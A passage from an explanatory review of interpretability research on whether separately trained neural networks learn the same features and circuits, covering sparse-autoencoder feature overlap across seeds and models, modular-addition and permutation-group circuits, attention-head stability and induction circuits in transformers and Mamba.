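Simple features matched more closely than complex ones, a difference the average doesn't show. More than 30% of Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature, but these near-perfect matches were mostly features for single tokens, such as a prefix or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had best correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features whose best correlation was below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Complex features have lower correlations partly because of the measure. For example, two features may both respond to legal disputes, but their correlation is lower if one responds more strongly to contracts and the other to crime. Wang and colleagues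 also warn that SAEs recover only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss may differ more between models.

The more recent *SharedSAE* (2026) builds a common dictionary from the start for four families of language model (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). In one test, the researchers built the dictionary from three of the models, froze it, and trained only an encoder and decoder to connect the fourth model to it. The result explained at least 94% as much of the variation in the fourth model's activations as an SAE trained on that model alone. A single list of features therefore seems to serve all four families quite well. But the training fits the fourth model's activations to an existing list, so this is weaker evidence than a match between independently trained dictionaries.

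### Retraining only the SAE

In Wang's data, the SAEs accounted for most of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this effect directly. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They ran Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

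By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

The share of features that return depends on how researchers build and train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. Overlap fell when they increased either k or the size of the dictionary, and rose with longer training. It was higher for an older type of SAE that uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total activation. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% overlap for SAEs of that type on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries. *Base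 Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3% for an SAE with only 15 features, retrained five times.

Features without a match can still be interpretable. One SAE on Pythia-160M had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy whether the feature was active in a passage. The closest feature the matching found in the other SAE had an alignment of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations, but that we shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

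Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked a finer question, namely how often each individual feature returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, again varying only the starting weights. They chose one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other N = 95. If eᵢ is the decoder direction of anchor feature i, and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is that of feature j in SAE number k, the estimated reappearance probability is

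p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if SAE k contains a close enough match and 0 otherwise. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 SAEs has a p̂ of 0.8.

The mean was about 0.75. Just over half of the features (52%) were "stable", with a p̂ of at least 0.95, meaning they had a match in 91 or more of the other SAEs. Another 10% were "unstable", with a match in four or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so these features aren't simply a sign of unfinished training.

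Stable features accounted for most of the useful signal. They were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, against 0.18% for unstable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one and measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the layer and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction. Even then, removing stable features worsened both measures much more. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a rarely active feature could still matter a great deal in the few places where it is active.

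The automatic descriptions of stable and unstable features also differed. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. This result appears to conflict with Wang's finding that simple features match best, but Wang's group compared strengths of activation, which counts against broad features, while Gerasimov's compared directions. Many stable features in GPT-2 are also simple, such as those for a single word.

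### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

Gerasimov and colleagues' mean p̂ is an average share of features matched between pairs of SAEs, which is also what Paulo and Belrose report. Suppose an anchor SAE has four features, of which three appear in every other SAE and one appears in none. The mean p̂ is 0.75, and each of the other SAEs contains 75% of the anchor's features. The higher figure therefore doesn't come from giving each feature 95 chances to find a match.

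Gerasimov's group let several features have the same partner, but this also matters little. When they switched to one-to-one Hungarian matching, they got almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more important difference is that they ignored the encoder, so unlike Paulo and Belrose, they could count pairs of features that are active at different times.

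Requiring encoders to match as well as decoders can greatly reduce the share of features counted as returning. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. In one standard configuration, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but under 2% met the stricter rule for encoder and decoder together. The gap is probably smaller in most language models, but the same pair of dictionaries can yield very different figures depending on the matching rule.

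Dictionary size is the other likely reason. Gerasimov's SAEs had 16,384 features, compared with 32,768 and 131,072 in the main results of Paulo and Belrose, who found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows. A larger dictionary can still have more reproducible features despite the lower share, since 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000, while 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000.

The two studies also used different networks and layers, so we can't say exactly how much each factor contributes. Longer training tends to increase agreement, but Paulo and Belrose found less agreement after training on 8 billion tokens than Gerasimov's group did after training on 1 billion, so training length probably doesn't explain the gap.

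### Making SAEs agree

Different SAEs learn different features because they are trained to reconstruct activations, and different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with varying amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of features matched it under a strict rule, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. They also proved that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will approach the same features as one trained on all of it under certain conditions, including that every best solution contains the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, more data won't determine which one training finds.

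One remedy is to change the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
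| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, each gain in stability came with worse reconstruction. A loss that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little could also reduce instability, but it made reconstruction substantially worse.

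Pooling features from several runs largely avoided that drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. This SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. However, some of the chosen features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that directions specific to one run help with reconstruction.

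Jedryszek and Crook instead penalized the squared size of the SAE's weights (an L2 penalty). For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also deactivated about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in one setting. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, since 2% of 16,384 is about 330 and 35% of 1,699 is about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't compare their SAEs with small ones trained without the penalty.

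The penalty did have a practical benefit. Adding a feature's direction to the model's activations shifted the model's text towards the expected concept in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures cover only features with a valid description, which were 185 of the 300 sampled with the penalty and all 300 sampled without it.

Greater agreement between seeds doesn't by itself show that the features are closer to the ones the network really uses. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer every time on the same data, but few researchers would call its directions the network's true features. Changing the data is a more demanding test. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) did this with embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They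 trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that the SAEs from any two collections shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For PCA, the figure was usually 0% and never more than 15%.

Peng and colleagues take this as support for "atomic" features, a unique set of directions from which a model builds its representations. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary, and that the inputs combine those directions in sufficiently varied ways. They then prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2K directions for a single activation. For example, a person who has always seen trees beside pavements might invent one word for the pair, but would then need a second word to cancel the pavement when describing a tree alone. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are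 more economical.

From this they predict that an SAE of limited size will recover the most common atoms first, and that larger SAEs will keep them and add more. About 70% of the features in their SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. This is hard to explain if every dictionary divides up the activations arbitrarily. However, the proof assumes that atoms exist, and the remaining 30% could be atoms that training missed or features that were never atomic. Stability is therefore fairly good evidence that common features are real, but weak evidence for rare ones.

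### Neurons, directions and subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, those that fail to return in a new SAE, lie in much the same subspace from one SAE to another. The effective rank of these features, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which their directions spread, was about 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The leading directions of the unstable features in one SAE accounted for the unstable features in another almost as well as the other SAE's own leading directions did.

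The comparison with the other SAE's own directions matters because some overlap between subspaces this large is inevitable. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a vector's squared length on average.

Gerasimov's group used artificial data to show how SAEs can recover the same subspace in different runs without recovering the same features within it. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions. The first 80 pointed in generic directions, and the last 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Features in the plane are harder to recover because if two at right angles are active together, their sum points halfway between them, where a third feature might lie, and that vector alone doesn't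 show whether two features were active or one. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this is one mechanism that could produce unstable features, and that it may not explain all of them in real models.

In practice, the best unit depends on the feature. Single neurons are too narrow, since the search in GPT-2 and Pythia found matches for only a few per cent of them. Directions are a reasonable unit for common features that return in nearly every SAE. For many of the rest, there is good evidence only that the subspace recurs, which is a much weaker result, as the three-axis example showed.

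All 96 of Gerasimov's SAEs were trained on the same network, so the recurring subspace is a property of that network and might not appear in a retrained one. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues found shared subspaces in separately trained image classifiers, but they compared neurons, not SAE features. A direct test would be to train several SAEs on each of several retrained language models. If a feature returned in 95% of new SAEs on its own network but in none on another network, even after a suitable alignment, the difference would come from the networks themselves.

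## Whether the same circuits return

Two networks can compute the same feature in different ways, so step 2 of the argument from recurrence needs evidence about how each network computes it. Researchers usually recover only part of a circuit in a large language model. Small networks trained on arithmetic are the best place to start because researchers can often work out nearly the whole circuit.

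### Adding with waves

The most studied task is addition modulo a prime number p, where the answer is the remainder left after dividing a + b by p. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, with no hint of their size, and gives every possible answer c a score. Nanda and colleagues (2023) took apart a small transformer trained on this task with p = 113. As Chughtai and colleagues describe that result, the scores have the form

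score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The sum runs over a few whole-number frequencies k, each of which may have its own weight. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so every cosine equals 1. For any other c, each cosine is below 1.

The network first looks up the cosine and sine of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, then combines them into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p. Finally, fixed output weights turn those two numbers into a score for every c at once, using the identity cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y.

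For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. Modulus 7 has three distinct frequencies, and the last two columns show two networks that each use a different pair.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | 0.40 |
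| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | 0.40 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, and adding a second widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter far more for p = 113, because with k = 1 alone the answers on either side of the right one score 0.998. Both networks in the table answer correctly, but the first network's runners-up are 0 and 2, while the second's are 3 and 6.

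Modulo 113, frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosines, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies. Networks trained in separate runs use different subsets of them. If a network uses five, there are more than 3.8 million possible sets, so two runs will hardly ever produce the same one.

We should expect networks to disagree about frequencies on this task. In addition modulo 7, doubling every number keeps correct sums correct, so 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2. This relabelling also turns a network that uses frequency 1 into one that uses frequency 2. Since the network's lookup tables start out random and its inputs don't show which symbol stands for which number, only chance and the selection of training examples favour one frequency over another. Two networks with different frequencies may therefore differ in much the same harmless way as two networks with their neurons in a different order.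 A fairer test of strong universality needs a task whose possible solutions are not relabelled copies of each other.

### Reordering five objects

Chughtai and colleagues studied networks that combine the 120 ways to reorder five objects, which form the group S₅. A network can do this by multiplying matrices that stand for the reorderings, and a set of such matrices is called a representation. Apart from a trivial one, S₅ has six representations that can't be broken down into smaller ones, with matrices of size 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Relabelling can't turn the 1 × 1 matrices into 4 × 4 ones, so a network that uses one set really does differ from a network that uses the other.

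In the main experiment, a network with 128 hidden neurons used two of the six representations. The sign representation is a single number, 1 if a reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and two were never active. The scores that the theory predicts from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's actual scores.

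The standard representation gives an answer c a score equal to the number of objects c puts in the correct place, minus 1. The right answer gets 4, and an answer with two objects swapped gets 2. The sign alone can't identify the answer, because 60 reorderings share each sign, but it helps rule out answers that are one swap away. If the standard and sign representations have equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the best wrong answer gets 2, so the gap grows from 2 to 3.

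Chughtai and his co-authors then trained the same network from 50 seeds. Most runs used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used more. The other 4 × 4 representation and the two 5 × 5 ones appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 one never appeared. Networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but they did not learn the rest strictly in order of size. The researchers had expected networks to learn the simplest representations that suffice, and this was only roughly true. Fewer runs learned the second 4 × 4 representation than the standard one, although it would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

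"A Toy Model of Universality" (2023) also examined six groups besides S₅, with four seeds for each group and architecture. The networks learned the same general method throughout, though transformers consistently used fewer representations than simpler networks did, despite having more parameters. The paper concluded from this evidence that universality holds in its weak form but not its strong form. The S₅ results leave room for something in between, because a researcher who predicted that a new run would learn the sign and standard representations would often be right, even though neither is guaranteed to appear.

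### Matrices or cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) disputes the account of the general method. It reverse-engineers one-hidden-layer networks trained on S₅ and on S₆, the reorderings of six objects, and argues that they break the problem up using subgroups rather than multiplying representation matrices. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the 24 reorderings in S₅ that leave the first object in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed reordering gives a coset, such as the 24 reorderings that move the first object to third place.

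A network could use cosets to solve the task by tracking each object separately. Suppose the first reordering moves object 1 to third place, and the second moves whatever is in third place to fifth. Object 1 must then end up fifth, wherever the other objects go. The network could add 1 to the score of every answer that puts object 1 fifth, and do the same for the other four objects. Each answer's total score would then be the number of objects it puts in the correct place. These scores differ from those of the standard representation only by a constant of 1.

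The two accounts can therefore predict the same outputs, and only evidence from the hidden layer can distinguish them. Chughtai and colleagues' evidence from that layer is mixed. When they removed the directions that correspond to the product matrix in the standard representation, the loss (a measure of error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, so the network needs those directions. But the directions explained only 11% of the variance in the neurons concerned, and the matrices of the two inputs explained most of the rest. A network that never multiplies matrices could also have a direction for the product matrix, because the entries of that matrix carry the same information as the cosets. The ablation therefore doesn't show how the hidden neurons compute what they contribute to the output.

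### The clock and the pizza

There is a similar dispute about the middle step of modular addition, in which the network gets from angles for a and b to an angle for a + b. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods. Both start by placing a and b on a circle, at angles α = 2πka/p and β = 2πkb/p.

The clock method multiplies the coordinates. Since cos α cos β − sin α sin β = cos(α + β), and a matching formula gives the sine, the result is a point on the circle at angle α + β. The name comes from turning a clock hand by α and then by β.

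The pizza method adds the two points, or equivalently takes their midpoint, which lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to detect which line it is. These lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. The method works badly if the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. For one frequency, its score is

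|cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ),

where γ is the angle for c. This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b.

For example, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. At k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case, while the pizza gives it 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. At k = 2, the pizza's score for 2 + 6 is 0.90, so a second frequency can compensate where the first gives a low score. Researchers can tell the methods apart by testing whether the scores depend on a − b.

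Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the settings or the starting weights could lead to either method, and that some networks used both in parallel. Two networks can therefore share the frequency and the features for a and b but add them by different operations, in which case step 1 holds and step 2 fails.

### How abstract the description is

McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, try to describe the clock and pizza circuits as one algorithm. They compare the circuits to different machine code compiled from the same program. They argue that this program is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one modular problem into several smaller ones.

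The exact version works when the modulus has factors. For example, one can add 7 and 12 modulo 15 by working modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. The sum leaves remainder 1 modulo 3, so the answer is 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. It leaves remainder 4 modulo 5, so the answer is 4, 9 or 14. Each list is a coset, and the method intersects them to get 4.

A prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the network uses approximate cosets, which are the sets of numbers on which a wave is positive. The table for 3 + 5 modulo 7 contains an example. At k = 1, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2. At k = 2, they are 1, 4 and 5. Only 1, the correct answer, is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues report that approximate cosets describe the neurons well in every architecture they tested.

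So whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on the level of description:

| Description of the network | Do separately trained networks agree? |
|---|---|
| It gives the right answers | Yes, if training succeeds |
| It intersects approximate cosets | Yes, in the tests by McCracken and colleagues |
| It uses the clock or the pizza | It varies with settings and starting weights |
| It uses a particular set of frequencies | Usually not |

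Different networks can easily be made to fit the same description if it is vague enough, so an abstract algorithm is only interesting if some successful network could have failed to fit it. The algorithm that McCracken and his co-authors propose meets this condition, because a network could give the right answers from a complete lookup table, which would not be an intersection of approximate cosets. Networks of this type do start by memorising their training examples, and switch to a general method much later.

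The level of description that matters also depends on what we want to predict. We need the frequencies to predict which wrong answers will score closest to the correct one, and we need to know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm to predict which sums will give a weak score. The abstract description is enough to know what to look for in a network nobody has examined yet, and it is probably the most that someone studying a new model can count on.

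### Attention heads in retrained language models

Nobody has a description this complete for an ordinary language model, so researchers compare parts of the mechanism. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made the largest such comparison of attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 1,210 GPT-style models of 26 kinds, which varied in depth, number of heads, optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and whether they had MLPs. They trained 50 models of each kind with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and five of each of two versions of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers.

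For each text, an attention head produces a table of how much each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. The tokens are the same in every run, so researchers can compare these tables without aligning the networks' axes. To score a head, Bali and colleagues compared its tables with those of every head in the same layer of another run. For each pair of heads, they averaged the cosine between the tables over 100 prompts, and they kept the best match. The head's stability is the average of these best matches over all the other runs.

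The first and last layers were the most stable. In one model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was always around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most matches were still within the same layer, though heads in the middle layers often matched heads in a neighbouring layer.

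These scores have no obvious zero point. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the current one. Their attention overlaps only on the first token, which can attend only to itself. The cosine between their tables on a prompt of T tokens is 1/T, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply with longer prompts and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop could come from the measure itself.

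The dip in stability in the middle layers also needs careful interpretation. Heads in the early and late layers resemble the others in their layer, while the middle heads are the most distinctive. A good match is easier to find among 8 similar heads than for a head with an unusual function, so high stability in the first layer may mean only that every run has many heads of a common type. Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this problem for neurons by subtracting the best match found after random mixing, and a comparable baseline for heads would make the figures easier to interpret.

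Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam, a standard optimiser, and with AdamW, a variant whose weight decay steadily shrinks the weights. The two sets predicted text about equally well, but heads were substantially more stable with AdamW in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs. The researchers had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 kinds of model with more than two layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, and each figure rests on only 4 to 12 layers. The AdamW experiment is better evidence because it changed the training and measured the result. It also means that a finding such as "middle heads are unstable" partly depends on how the model was trained.

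To see whether unstable heads matter, the researchers ablated heads one at a time. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more for predicting text. The correlations within layers are small and noisy, so this only hints that important heads are harder to find again in another training run.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. The researchers scored it with CKA, so we can't directly compare the size of the difference, but the result is plausible because several heads can divide up a job differently and still add the same total to the stream. This helps with step 1 but makes step 2 harder. A difference between single heads also doesn't prove that the mechanism is different, since the circuit may be the same if we count the heads as a group.

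Attention tables also omit what a head copies, so even a perfect match is only partial evidence that two heads do the same job.

### A head that changes layer

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, followed heads with a more specific role. They studied how a model separates the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between the model's vectors for the word in two sentences, and tested how well these distances predicted people's judgements of how related the two meanings are.

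In Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, two heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly from the noun to the word before it at about the time the model's performance improved. Setting the query and key weights of these heads to zero removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original score than doing the same to two other heads in that layer.

They then tracked attention and performance in nine further runs. Performance improved sharply at similar points in every run, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Trott's previous-token heads in this model formed in the same two layers. These are probably the same heads, because in the test sentences the word that settles the meaning comes just before the noun.

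A further test supports this reading for one of the two heads. When Rivière and Trott inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mainly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". Calling both "disambiguation heads" would therefore overstate what the first one does. Pythia-410M, a larger model, had heads that kept attending to the informative word when it moved or changed its part of speech. But ablating six of these heads had a very small effect, and no effect in the final layers, perhaps because other heads have similar functions.

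The heads responsible can even change within one run. Early in the training of Pythia-14M, ablating one of the two layer-3 heads did more damage than ablating the other, but later this reversed. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits for several simple tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens. Here too, individual heads took up or gave up roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Models of different sizes also developed similar types of component at similar points in training.

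This is encouraging for anyone who studies a small model to learn about a larger one. But the constancy is in the algorithm and the types of head, which corresponds to the second row of the modular addition table, not the last. And because all the Pythia models learn from the same text, agreement between sizes is weak evidence of what would happen with different data.

### Induction heads and their counterpart in Mamba

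The induction circuit, which predicts "Dursley" after "Mr" if "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, is the best candidate for a universal circuit in language models. Olsson and colleagues (2022) described it in transformers of many sizes. They found that it forms around the time models get markedly better at using earlier text, and that ablating induction heads harms this ability.

The induction circuit also returns when researchers change the seed. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with two layers of eight heads each, no MLPs and 3 million parameters. In their main run, two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token and two in the second layer are induction heads. The circuit formed over two stages of training that ended at step 17,500 of 50,000. They trained three more copies with different starting weights and a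 different data order.

To compare the runs, the researchers measured the "susceptibility" of each head for many tokens in context. This compares how small changes to the head's weights affect the model overall with how they affect its prediction of one token. If the changes that harm the model also make that token less likely, the head probably helps to predict it. The pattern of susceptibilities distinguished the heads of the induction circuit in all four runs. The researchers also mapped the tokens for each run, placing those with similar patterns close together, and the four maps had much the same layout and developed in much the same way. Comparing the layouts is a matter of visual judgement, and the maps group tokens without tracing the connections between heads, so they are stronger evidence for a common division of labour than for a common circuit.

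Mamba is a harder test because it has no attention heads. Each layer has a running state and a short convolution that mixes a token with the three before it. Wang and colleagues, who compared the SAE features of Mamba and Pythia, also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that inserts the saved value along chosen routes through the network and holds the other routes fixed.

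They worked backwards from the prediction. Suppose the text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again. They first inserted states from a run with a different surname, one layer at a time, at the token just before the second "Mr". This reduced the score of "Dursley" most in layer 17, with a weaker effect in layer 20. They then found that the name was written into layer 17's state at the token after "Dursley", not at "Dursley" itself. Finally, they changed the convolution's inputs at that token. Corrupting either "Mr" or "Dursley" significantly affected the result, so the convolution must combine the two words before the layer stores them.

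A transformer links "Mr" and "Dursley" at the "Dursley" token. In Mamba, the convolution joins them one token later, and the state stores the pair until "Mr" comes up again. Wang and colleagues conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm, since both link a token with its predecessor and later use the predecessor to retrieve it. They call Mamba's one-token delay "off-by-one" and saw signs of it in another task. They don't know why it occurs. They compared the two circuits by inspection and did not measure how similar they are.

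Mamba and the transformer fail the standard in step 2, which requires the same circuit, because their components and connections differ. The algorithm they share is still specific enough to be informative, since a network could also complete familiar names by memorising them. Because the circuits differ, an edit to what the model stores at the token after "Dursley" should disrupt recall in Mamba but leave the transformer's induction circuit intact.

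### When one seed takes another route

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a difference even between runs of a single small architecture. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ). Their basic task had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict which closing bracket can come next, the model needs to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

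In the usual solution, the first layer (layer 0) spreads its attention widely, and the head in the second (layer 1) attends almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. In the basic model with 64-dimensional vectors, the layer 1 head gave that bracket about 98% to 99.7% of its attention, compared with about 1.3% under an even spread. In models trained on harder versions of the task, blocking this connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection. Activation patching also indicated that the layer 1 attention step matters, since restoring the correct activations just before it recovered nothing and restoring them just after it recovered everything.

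Sharma and colleagues found this mechanism in other runs, but in one seed that reached comparable accuracy, the specialised attention was in layer 0. They call this "a qualitatively different circuit" and leave the explanation open.

The change of layer probably also changes how the network matches brackets. In the usual solution, the head in layer 1 relies on directions that carry information about the nesting. When Sharma and colleagues removed these directions from its queries and keys, its attention to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. A head in layer 0 lacks this information because a bracket's depth depends on all the brackets before it, and before any attention has taken place, each token's vector depends only on the token and its position. The unusual network must therefore find the matching bracket some other way, or divide the job differently between its layers.

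A second task produced a similar exception. The researchers trained the same architecture to choose a verb form that agrees with the subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key". All four seeds were 99.2% to 99.4% accurate. For three of them, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in layer 1 reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also passed some of the information through layer 0, so blocking layer 1 alone did not disable it, but blocking both layers did.

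Four runs are too few to estimate how common such exceptions are. One exception in four runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%. If the true rate were 25%, a study with three runs would find no exceptions 42% of the time. The models are also very small, with one head per layer, and a larger model has many more ways to divide up a task.

The fourth seed shows that tests, like circuits, may not carry over from one run to another. A researcher who had worked out the mechanism on one of the other three runs would naturally check a new network by blocking layer 1. On the fourth network, that test would have made attention to the subject look inessential, although the network could not do the task without it.

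## What causes recurrence

Separately trained networks often share features and sometimes share circuits. How strongly this recurrence supports one explanation depends on how likely it would be under other explanations.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a feature for quoted text returns in a new training run, and we want to know whether a dedicated circuit computes it, as step 3 of the argument from recurrence claims. Before the new run, we think a dedicated circuit is as likely as not. If the feature would return with probability 0.9 given a dedicated circuit, and also with probability 0.9 if components with many other jobs compute it, its return tells us nothing and the probability stays at 50%. If the second figure is 0.6 instead, Bayes' rule gives

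(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6,

so the probability of a dedicated circuit rises to 60%. Even a feature that nearly always returns is weak evidence unless it would return less often without such a circuit.

Recurrence could come from regularities in the data, the demands of the task, the architecture and optimiser, shared training data or ancestry, or the measurement tool. Testing step 4 requires separating the effect of the architecture and optimiser from the rest.

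### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known account of convergence combines several of these causes. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The argument has five steps:

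1. The same world produces all training data. A photograph and its caption are two records of one event.
2. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that does many tasks.
3. A larger network can compute more functions, so the best representation is more likely to be within its reach.
4. Many functions would still fit the data, but training favours simple ones, and does so more strongly in larger networks.
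5. The representation that remains reflects which events occur together in the world.

For the last step, Huh and colleagues give a proof in an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell observations that occurred close together from random pairs. An ideal network of this type assigns observations a and b vectors whose dot product is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

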